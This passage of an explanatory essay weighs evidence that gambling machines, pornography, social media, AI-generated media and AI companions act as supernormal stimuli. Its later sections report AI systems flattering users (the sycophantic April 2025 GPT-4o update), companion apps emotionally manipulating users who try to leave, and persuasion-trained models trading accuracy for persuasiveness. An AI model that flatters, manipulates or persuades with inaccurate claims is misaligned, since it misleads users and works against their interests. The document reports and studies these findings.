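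Exploitation is easier to show for gambling machines than for food, because the operator's income is the player's loss. If a player bets a dollar every six seconds on a machine that keeps 10 per cent of the money, the expected loss is $60 an hour. A faster machine or a longer session raises the operator's income and the player's losses equally.

It is harder to say what natural good a slot machine player neglects. No experiment has compared a slot machine with the kind of uncertain foraging it supposedly imitates, so the claim that the machine produces a stronger response rests on analogy. The harm is well documented. A 2024 review in *The Lancet Public Health* by Lucy Tran and colleagues estimated that about 1.4 per cent of all adults, and about 16 per cent of adults who used online casino or slot games, had a gambling problem. Some of the difference may be because people who already have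 a problem choose these games.

### Pornography

The neurosurgeon Donald Hilton made the best-known claim that pornography is a supernormal stimulus. In *Pornography addiction* (2013), he argues that obsessive pornography use can be an addiction, and that the rapid novelty and "supranormal stimulus" of internet pornography may strengthen the addiction.

*Is Internet Pornography Causing Sexual Dysfunctions?* gives more specific reasons. Video arouses people more than other forms of pornography or fantasy, new sexual images arouse them more than familiar ones, and material they choose themselves arouses them more than material chosen for them. None of these findings compares pornography with the natural object, a willing partner. They suggest why a viewer might prefer a video website to a magazine, but they don't show whether he would prefer it to sex.

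Critics have mostly attacked the idea that pornography is addictive. *Neuroscience research fails to support claims*, a reply to an earlier article Hilton co-wrote, accused him and his co-author of misreading brain research to argue that heavy use damages the brain. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Ley, Prause and Finn (2014) objected that nobody had stated a model of pornography addiction that evidence could refute, and that no study had shown the shift from liking to wanting that occurs with drugs. They argued that a stronger brain response to sexual images is not enough to show addiction, because football fans respond more strongly to pictures of their own team.

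The point about wanting is now partly out of date. Robinson and Berridge say that brain scans have since shown unusually strong reactions to sexual cues in people treated for compulsive sexual behaviour. But *Online Porn Addiction*, a 2019 review that accepts the supernormal explanation, acknowledges that most of the research used small samples of heterosexual men and examined them only once. Such studies cannot show whether pornography caused the reactions.

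Psychologists also disagree about what people mean when they say they cannot stop. Ley and colleagues cite a study in which religious conflict was the main reason people gave for having a problem with pornography. Someone who thinks all pornography is wrong may regret ten minutes a month, so regret alone is not evidence that pornography has overridden a healthy preference. That person may still be right to want to stop. The World Health Organization recognises compulsive sexual behaviour disorder but classifies it as an impulse control disorder, not an addiction.

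Estimates of how many people have a problem with pornography vary widely. Ley and colleagues estimate that about 0.6 per cent of men and 0.4 per cent of women in the United States do. They started with survey research in which 0.8 per cent of men and 0.6 per cent of women said that out-of-control sexual behaviour interfered with their lives, then lowered those figures to allow for cases that did not involve pornography or that clinicians would not confirm. *Impact of COVID-19 on adolescent sexual life and attitudes* cites figures of 5 to 14 per cent for problematic use among adolescents, though "problematic" can cover milder difficulties.

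The best test of neglect is whether pornography replaces sex with a partner. In *Pornography use and romantic relationships* (2020), Marie-Pier Vaillancourt-Morel and colleagues asked 217 couples to keep diaries for 35 days. Pornography use was associated with higher odds of sex with a partner for women and for men with male partners, but lower odds for men with female partners. Pornography might have replaced sex for the men with female partners, but they might also have watched it because their partner was away or not interested.

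Population trends are also hard to interpret. Peter Ueda and colleagues (2020) found that the share of American men aged 18 to 24 who had not had sex in the past year rose from about 19 per cent in 2000–2002 to 31 per cent in 2016–2018. Internet pornography spread during those years, but so did smartphones and online games. Scott South and Lei Lei (2021) attributed part of a decline in casual sex among young men to less drinking, more computer gaming and more men living with their parents. There is no good evidence yet that pornography displaces partnered sex for most users, and no long-term experiment has tested this.

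### How social media feeds are tuned

People who call social media a supernormal stimulus usually mean that it exaggerates social cues. A villager might win the approval of a few dozen people, whereas a post can collect thousands of likes. A feed also offers gossip, attractive faces and signs of other people's success faster than any gathering could. These comparisons of quantity are reasonable, but they do not show that people find a hundred likes more rewarding than a good conversation.

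Companies' attempts to increase use are better documented. For *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024) created accounts as European teenagers on 17 of the largest platforms. They found 583 instances of designs that prolong use, with twice as many on social media platforms as on the others. They sorted the designs into those that entice people to start, pressure them through social obligations, lull them into continuing or make it hard to leave. They did not measure how much time each design adds.

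Software usually ranks the posts in a social media feed by estimating how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or keep watching each one, multiplying each probability by a weight, and adding the results. Suppose one post has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment, while an angrier post has chances of 4 and 3 per cent. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment 2, the first post scores 0.12 and the angrier one 0.10. If the weight of a comment rises to 5, the scores become 0.15 and 0.19, and the angrier post ranks first. The company can use A/B tests to find the weights that produce the most activity.

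Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The engagement-based feed contained more angry posts and more posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what users said they wanted, at least for political posts.

### Paying people to use it less

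In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as habit formation, in which use today increases demand tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. They measured both in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones, covering Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

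To measure habit, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

To measure self-control, the economists let other participants set daily limits on each app. The limits took effect the next day and in most cases could not be overridden immediately. Using them was optional and unpaid, but 78 per cent of these participants set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants would have paid $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three weeks.

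Allcott and colleagues then used a mathematical model to estimate that use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent, if people had no self-control problems. This is a larger fall than the limits produced, because in the model using less on one day also weakens the habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade, and the participants had volunteered for a study of phone use during the first year of the pandemic. The surveys also guided them through setting limits, so just making limits available would probably reduce use less.

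### Taking people off social media

The payments improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The limits improved it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement was in concentration, and neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

In an earlier experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks also improved in subjective well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. They gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. This is some evidence that Facebook had been taking time away from friends and family, though it had also been taking time away from television.

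The largest experiment took place before the 2020 American presidential election and included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the control groups did so for one, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Participants had agreed to deactivate their accounts for money, and their friends mostly stayed, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if everyone left.

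Newer research is mixed. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked 467 adults to block mobile internet access on their phones for two weeks. Attention, mental health and well-being improved on average, and people spent more time exercising and seeing others in person. Ninety-one per cent improved on at least one of the three outcomes, but 87.5 per cent would do so by chance if each outcome were independently as likely to rise as to fall. Only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days.

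In a 2025 meta-analysis, Laura Lemahieu and colleagues combined ten studies of giving up social media, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. In another 2025 study, symptoms of depression fell by about a quarter among young adults who gave it up for a week. That study had no control group, and people who choose to take a break may expect to feel better.

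### Use people regret and use they endorse

These averages combine people with very different attitudes to their own use. *Digital addiction* (2026), a later summary by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, reports that about 42 per cent of their participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Most thought their phone made their life better, and 19 per cent thought it made their life worse.

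The model's estimates are similar. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than an hour for 32 per cent, including 13 per cent for whom they added more than 100 minutes. Without these problems, participants would still average about 107 minutes of use a day. Someone who spends three hours a day talking to distant relatives may be happy with all of it, while someone else may regret half an hour of short videos.

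Allcott and colleagues apply the same distinction to design. They call a feature addictive if people use it when it is available but would reject it in advance, and merely engaging if they would also choose it in advance. Both kinds increase time on the app, so a company that measures only time spent cannot tell them apart. Setting a limit for tomorrow is a choice in advance, so the experiment comes close to Ainslie's test of whether a preference is temporary.

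A product can also benefit its users overall even if they regret some of their use. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for American users. Estimates of the total value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Endorsement is also limited evidence, since some people may want an account only because their friends have one.

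### How the four cases compare

| Case | Stronger response than to the natural good | Neglect of the natural good | Harm | Share of users affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | In addicted people, though most rats preferred sweet water to cocaine | Clear in addiction | Severe | 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted |
| Gambling machines | Uncertain cues attract rats more than certain ones; no direct test in people | Clear in severe cases, though the natural good is hard to identify | Clear, especially financial | About 16% of adults who use online casino or slot games |
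| Pornography | Not tested against a partner | Mixed, from surveys and diaries | Disputed | Estimates from under 1% of adults to 5–14% of adolescents |
| Social media | Not tested against company | Some; people who left spent part of the time with others | Small on average | 32% of participants used it over an hour a day more than they would without self-control problems |

The figures in the last column measure different things and do not rank the products by danger. The heroin figure is based on everyone who ever tried the drug, while the gambling figure is based on recent players. The harms also differ in size, since an hour of unwanted scrolling is a much smaller loss than heroin addiction.

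Drugs have the best evidence of neglect and harm, but they are the least like a classic supernormal stimulus such as a painted rod, because they bypass the senses. Gambling machines work through the senses, and their harm is nearly as clear. The case for calling pornography and social media supernormal is weaker, mainly because researchers have seldom compared them with the sex or company they are supposed to outdo. Researchers could test social media by offering people a choice between an hour with friends and an hour on their phones, with equal effort and cost, both a day ahead and on the spot.

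## Whether AI-generated media draws a stronger response than human work

Researchers can compare AI-generated media with human work more easily than they can compare a phone with an hour among friends. They can give a reader two stories of similar length, hide where each came from and ask which one the reader enjoyed more, much as ethologists offered gulls a choice of two eggs. Neuroscientists have come closer to Tinbergen's experiments by using AI to make pictures that excite cells in a monkey's brain more than photographs do.

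### Pictures made for neurons

Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain that helps monkeys and people recognise objects, respond more strongly to some pictures than to others. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) searched for the picture that drew the strongest response from a given neuron. They combined an image generator with a genetic algorithm, the kind of search that Lehman used in his simulation. The generator was a neural network that had learned from more than a million photographs how to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a colour picture.

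The search began with 40 grey textures. A monkey saw each one for a tenth of a second while an electrode recorded how much the neuron fired. A program kept the ten lists whose pictures produced the most firing, made 30 new lists by mixing and randomly altering the earlier ones, and showed the monkey the resulting pictures. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

In 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, neuronal firing in response to the generated pictures rose reliably during the search. Ponce and colleagues also showed the animals natural images, such as faces, bodies and places. The best generated picture drew a reliably stronger response than the best natural one in 24 experiments and a reliably weaker response in one. The other 21 showed no reliable difference.

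The generated pictures did not look like photographs. Among photographs, one neuron responded best to those of monkeys' faces and torsos, but the search for its ideal picture repeatedly ended with a brown shape topped by a pinkish patch with small dark spots. Ponce and colleagues suggest that such pictures exaggerate features beyond anything the animal would normally see, as in peak shift. An earlier draft of the paper was titled *Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks*.

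The comparison unfairly favored the generated pictures, because a full run tries about 7,500 of them, while the sets of natural images contained 108 or 2,550. But a larger collection of photographs would probably not have eliminated the difference. In a further test, the researchers used a computer model to search as many as 100,300 photographs for those most similar to a neuron's best generated picture. The neurons responded more to these than to less similar photographs, and still more to the generated pictures.

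Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used a model's predictions instead of trial and error to create images that would raise neural firing. Their 2018 conference paper, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, describes the method. They recorded firing in V4, an earlier visual area, while two monkeys looked at 640 naturalistic images, and fitted an artificial neural network to predict it. Starting from random pixels, a program calculated how to change each pixel to raise the predicted firing, made the changes and repeated the process 700 times. In the 2018 results, 41 of 62 recording sites fired more to at least one of these pictures than to any of the 640 images. The share reported in the 2019 paper was 68 per cent.

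The evidence from human brains is weaker. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) generated pictures designed to activate each of five visual areas and showed them to volunteers in a brain scanner. Four of the five areas responded more to their own pictures than to pictures made for other areas, although in one of the two volunteers the difference was reliable in only one area. Pictures based on the average of four people also worked on four others. But because these tests compare generated pictures with each other, they don't show whether a generated face activates a face area more than a photograph of a face does.

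*Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* extends the method to the amygdala, a region that helps process emotion, by generating pictures designed to activate a computer model of it. Even if the pictures also activate the real amygdala, the response could reflect either fear or pleasure.

### Why firing is not preference

None of these experiments shows that a monkey liked the pictures. The animals had to keep their gaze on a spot and could not choose what appeared there. Neurons in these areas help an animal identify what it sees, which is different from wanting it. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a single neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, and a monkey presumably doesn't value all three equally.

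A picture that excites one neuron may also have little effect on the rest of the brain. Ponce and colleagues partly addressed this by searching for pictures that raised the average response across up to 32 recording sites, and most sites fired more. To measure preference, they would have had to let the monkeys choose between a generated picture and a photograph, or record which one the monkeys looked at for longer.

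The experiments show how quickly a search can move beyond the range of natural stimuli when it gets a measured response to each attempt. Companies that train language models use similar feedback, but they measure people's approval instead of a neuron's firing.

### Early tests of faces and poems

The first well-known comparisons of AI and human work used systems that are now obsolete. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found that people could not tell computer-generated faces from photographs of real ones, and rated the generated faces as slightly more trustworthy, at 4.82 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale. They suggested that the generated faces looked more like an average face, which people tend to trust. If so, people trusted the faces more because they were unusually typical, which makes them a poor fit with supernormal stimuli such as a giant egg, where the preferred feature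 is exaggerated.

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that readers liked poems by ChatGPT 3.5, written in the style of famous poets, more than real poems by those poets. Readers were also more likely to think a human had written the AI poems than the real ones. Porter and Machery attributed this to the AI poems being simpler and easier to understand. Most of the readers did not read poetry regularly, and someone who finds Chaucer or T. S. Eliot difficult may prefer almost any plain verse, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

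### Stories that readers enjoy more

Both studies suggest that people like AI work because it is easy to take in. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) develop this into a general claim about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Drawing on the philosopher Tomas Kulka, they describe three features of kitsch, which is work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal. It deals with subjects that reliably evoke common emotions, such as children playing on grass. It presents them competently and conventionally, so that people recognise them at once. And it adds little to what people already thought or felt about them.

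Klinge and colleagues argue that training leads language models towards work with mass appeal. A model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, which favours common phrases and themes over original ones. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Klinge and colleagues call "an engine for promoting outputs with mass appeal". People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score highly.

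To compare readers' reactions to human and AI fiction, researchers took ten winning stories of about 500 words each from a flash fiction competition. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to summarise the premise of each story, then write a new one from the summary without seeing the original. In the main study, 101 people read pairs of stories without knowing their origin and said which story in each pair was kitschier and which they had enjoyed more.

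The AI story was the more enjoyable one in 67 per cent of 505 choices. Judgements of kitsch depended on what people meant by the word, so each reader first picked one of four definitions:

| Reader's definition of kitsch | Readers | AI story judged kitschier | AI story enjoyed more, if judged kitschier | AI story enjoyed more, if human story judged kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
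| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 28.6% | 90.7% |
| Quirky or niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 71.9% | 64.1% |

Only the top two definitions match the scholarly idea of kitsch, and readers who chose them mostly found the AI stories kitschier. Readers who equated kitsch with easy reading were also much more likely to enjoy the AI story if they thought it was the kitschier of the two. This fits a theory in psychology that people like things more when they are easier to process. If liking keeps rising with ease, a writer could exploit this by making prose easier to process than any natural conversation. But people may also find a story easy to read because they are enjoying it.

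The preference was clear, but a third of the choices went to the human story. The experiment used only ten pairs of stories, so it is uncertain how well the 67 per cent would hold for other stories, however many readers took part. It also can't show that training on human approval caused the appeal, because Klinge and colleagues tested only one finished model. To test this, they would need to compare stories from the same model before and after that training.

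In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked several AI models and graduates of creative writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations, while ordinary readers' judgements were mixed. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's version, by a wide margin for style and a smaller one for quality. Because the human writers were also imitating, the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the AI to the award-winning authors themselves.

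### Music and the gap between supply and demand

In the best-known recent test of AI music, conducted in 2025 for the streaming service Deezer, the polling company Ipsos played two AI-generated tracks and one human-made track to 9,000 people in eight countries. Ninety-seven per cent could not tell which were which. People who cannot tell two kinds of music apart have no reason to prefer either, so the survey shows that AI can match ordinary music, but not that it draws the stronger response expected of a supernormal stimulus.

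Deezer's figures suggest that AI music is much easier to make than to find an audience for. In September 2025 the company reported that 28 per cent of the new tracks it received were entirely AI-generated, but that such tracks accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of listening. It also judged much of that listening fraudulent, with software playing the tracks to generate royalties. The comparison somewhat understates their appeal, because Deezer leaves these tracks out of its recommendations and most new human music also goes almost unheard. Even so, the figures give no evidence that listeners find AI music hard to resist.

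### The penalty for a label

When people know that an AI made something, they usually rate it lower. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated paintings, each randomly labelled as human-made or AI-made. People liked the paintings more, and found them more beautiful and profound, when they were labelled as human-made, a difference that the label alone must have caused.

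Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found a similar effect for writing in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which reports 16 experiments with about 27,000 people. Readers rated the same text about 6 per cent lower on average when they believed an AI had written it. The penalty persisted across different kinds of writing and despite several attempts to reduce it. Readers seemed to find the writing less authentic when it was labelled as AI-generated.

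The penalty distinguishes these results from the animal experiments. A gull responds to an egg's size and pattern, and nothing suggests that it would reject the giant dummy if it could learn that the egg was artificial. People, however, often value a story partly because someone meant something by it. An unlabelled AI story may therefore be a case of decoupling, because it has the signs of a writer with something to say when no such writer exists, though a reader who only wants entertainment loses nothing.

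The penalty is small, though, and applies only when people know or suspect that a work is AI-generated. The experiments measured ratings, and someone who rates a labelled story slightly lower might still read it to the end.

### Cheap content for small audiences

*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) explains how "slop", a derogatory name for mass-produced AI content, could spread because of its ease of production alone. It describes typical slop as superficially competent, made with far less effort than it would take without AI, and suited to mass production.

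One argument is that people want more content than human makers can supply, especially on subjects that interest only a few. Suppose a short video earns a tenth of a cent per view. If it costs $500 to make, it needs 500,000 views to break even, so nobody will make it for an audience of 2,000. If AI cuts the cost to 50 cents, 500 views are enough. Some audiences are even smaller. A video of a stranger dancing has little value for most people, but a video that seems to show their own uncle dancing may be very funny to one family.

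On this account, content "does not have to be especially rewarding" when it is so easy to make or find, which makes it close to the opposite of a supernormal stimulus. Kommers and colleagues also think that slop can have aesthetic value. They point out that in 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's paintings and Tin Pan Alley songs as kitsch, and that Rockwell now has his own museum.

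*Why Slop Matters* presents no data, but its explanation can be tested. If slop mainly fills gaps, people should choose it when nobody has made a human equivalent and lose interest when one is available. The story experiment counts somewhat against this, because readers preferred the AI version even though an equally accessible human story on the same theme was next to it. Small audiences also can't explain the biggest hits, such as an AI-generated video with 186.5 million views about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one.

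### What users say about slop

That figure comes from *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), a study of how people describe AI slop on Reddit. Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from January 2023 to October 2025 and sorted them by theme. A post could fall under more than one theme.

About 59 per cent described defects, such as merged bodies, stories that made no sense, or animals in distress. Some people rejected work simply because an AI had made it, including a picture whose message they approved of. About 21 per cent complained about the platforms. People reported clicking "not interested" hundreds of times without getting rid of the videos, and suspected that automated accounts were inflating the number of likes. If they were right, views and likes are poor evidence of what people would choose.

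Only 13 per cent expressed enjoyment, but this isn't the share of viewers who enjoy AI videos, because "slop" is an insult and a search for the word mostly finds people who dislike the content. Some who liked a video argued that it was too good to be slop. Others enjoyed the videos because they were absurd, or called them a guilty pleasure. Their enjoyment looks more like enjoyment of a bad film than a response to an exaggerated version of something people already seek.

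### Feeds made entirely by AI

In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos. Within a week OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, where people could make videos of themselves and their friends. The app passed a million downloads in under five days, even though new users needed an invitation.

If AI video were much more attractive than human video, a feed containing only AI video should have been able to compete with TikTok. But Li and Banks describe Sora 2 as "now-defunct" in their 2026 paper, while Meta kept Vibes running into 2026 and tested it as a separate app. Sora's closure is only modest evidence that people lost interest, because companies can close a popular product that costs too much to run, and Sora also brought disputes over copyright and over videos of dead celebrities such as Robin Williams. The early rush of downloads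 is no better evidence of lasting appeal, since a new app can attract a million people who soon stop using it.

AI videos have continued to spread on platforms that also carry human-made ones. Li and Banks report that YouTube's chief executive made managing slop a priority for 2026 and that Pinterest introduced tools for filtering out AI images. A platform that carries both kinds of video could test the appeal of AI video by showing users AI and human-made videos on the same subjects equally often and recording which they watched to the end. Few such comparisons are public.

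### Persuasion

AI's clearest advantage over skilled people is in persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The researchers came from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Unlike most tests of AI media, the study compared AI with some of the best human performers and measured what people did as well as what they said.

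If AI-generated media persuades people more than any human does, it may do so because its arguments are better. A doctor may likewise persuade more patients than her colleagues do because she explains the evidence more clearly. Before calling the AI's effect supernormal, researchers would have to identify the cue that the AI exaggerates, as they would for any other stimulus.

An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), suggests a possible explanation. It tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the models persuaded largely by supplying a lot of information. Tailoring arguments to the individual had much less effect than training or instructing a model to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

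Someone who can make many specific factual claims about a subject in conversation usually knows it well, so the number of claims is a reasonable cue for whether to believe the speaker. An AI can produce far more claims in a minute than any canvasser, and training it to persuade can weaken the link between how many claims it makes and whether they are true. This would be a form of decoupling, though people probably learn to trust well-informed speakers and need not have evolved a special preference for them.

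Researchers could test the idea by keeping the number of claims constant and varying how many are true. If accurate and inaccurate versions persuaded people equally, even when they had time to check, they would be responding to the quantity of information and not its quality. This result would not show whether the persuasion was harmful. A person who gives more to an effective charity after talking to an AI may be glad of it later, while someone who gives to a fraud will not.

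## Whether AI companions displace human relationships or supplement them

People who confide in an AI companion may do so instead of talking to friends, or because they have no friends to talk to. If companions displace human relationships, they satisfy the desire for company without providing what company used to bring, such as help during an illness or an introduction to someone new. If they supplement relationships, they comfort people when nobody else would have. Each account probably describes some users, so researchers need to find out how many fit each one, and what users would have done without a companion.

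### What a companion exaggerates

Writers who call companions supernormal stimuli usually point to their constant availability, undivided attention, ready agreement and lack of any needs of their own.

Agreement is the easiest of these cues to compare with human behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. This is an example of sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter users more than accuracy or their interests warrant. The comparison did not include the users' friends, who may be more supportive than strangers. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the conflict than people who talked to a less agreeable one. They also trusted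 the sycophantic AI more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 228 Americans what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. The participants valued sympathy and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued information about equally from both. Another 391 people discussed a problem with an AI. Those who used a sycophantic version rated it higher for sympathy and reassurance, but not for information, than those who used a neutral one.

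In a further test, 500 people talked briefly to sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. The test compared AIs only with each other, so it does not show that people prefer an AI to a friend.

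A friend's attention is an informative cue partly because it is limited. Someone who gives up an evening to listen probably cares enough to help later. A chatbot can listen to millions of people at once, so its attention doesn't predict later help. This decoupling of attention from the help that normally goes with it harms users only if they needed that help.

### Training on approval

Training a model on people's ratings rewards flattery whenever people prefer it to accuracy. Suppose a developer scores each answer by adding its accuracy to its user approval multiplied by a weight *w*. An honest answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. Their totals are 0.9 + 0.5*w* and 0.6 + 0.9*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.75. A developer can therefore produce a flattering model unintentionally by giving approval slightly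 more weight.

OpenAI made a change of this kind to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the updated model praising foolish business plans and supporting a decision to stop taking medication, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. Users in A/B tests had seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

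The episode is good evidence that training on approval can accidentally produce sycophancy. But users complained so loudly that OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so flattery seems to lose some of its appeal when it becomes obvious.

Many users became attached to GPT-4o even without that update. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend or partner, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite another campaign to keep it. OpenAI said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people.

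*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes similar grief among users of the companion app Replika when the company removed the app's erotic role-play. This grief shows that people were attached, but not that the attachment had harmed them, since people also grieve for pets. The users who protested were also not a random sample of Replika's users.

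### When the user says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues mainly studied what companions do when a user tries to leave. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations included a goodbye, and the share was higher in longer conversations. They then tested 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, using GPT-4o to write the user's side of each conversation. In 37 per cent of cases the companion replied with what the researchers call emotional manipulation. It might complain that the user was leaving already, or say it had taken a selfie and ask whether the user wanted to see it.

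If companion users say goodbye about as often as users of those three chatbots, they would get such a reply in roughly 4 to 9 per cent of conversations. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, which resembles wanting without liking. But the replies also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that measured only conversation length could lose customers.

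Most of the apps' makers profit from longer use, but the farewell test does not show whether they designed the clingy replies. A model could also have learned such replies from fiction and other human writing.

### How many people use AI for company

Survey figures vary widely because the questions differ. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families about media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025. The Pew Research Center asked American teenagers a narrower question in a survey published in 2026. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,028 British adults before the trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

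| Survey | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, US teenagers | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, US teenagers | Used one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Pew, US teenagers | Used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Kirk and colleagues, UK adults | Used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues, UK adults | Did so weekly | 8% |
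| Kirk and colleagues, UK adults | Did so daily | 4% |

The highest figure includes teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity. Only about a third of the teenagers in that survey had used one for social interaction or relationships. About two-thirds of the users found these conversations less satisfying than talking to friends, and about one in ten found them more satisfying. Testing whether companions are supernormal requires this direct comparison with friends, and the answers suggest that most teenagers still find friends better company. The one in ten who preferred the companion conversations could still include many of the heaviest users.

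### Comfort in the short term

The best evidence that companions help comes from experiments that measure loneliness before and after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion also helped more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an AI assistant designed for tasks.

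De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Of the 406 people in this group, 23 per cent dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of a control group. If people who found the companion useless were more likely to leave, the results would make it look more helpful than it was. The researchers matched the two groups by age and other demographic traits, but this would not correct for people leaving because the companion disappointed them.

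An AI companion that only matches a stranger can still help someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone, but it isn't a supernormal stimulus, which should outdo a good friend. In one experiment in the same review, texting daily with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer. However, the peers had first met briefly in person, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. In another experiment, students who used a wellness companion for six weeks improved in well-being compared with students who did not.

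### Effects over several weeks

In one of the first large trials of longer-term use, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

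On average, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or something else unrelated to AI could have caused both changes. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used voice were a little less lonely than people who used text, and people assigned personal topics were a little lonelier than those who chose their own. But the type of chatbot also affected how long people talked, so adjusting for time makes these comparisons less reliable than comparisons between randomly assigned groups usually are.

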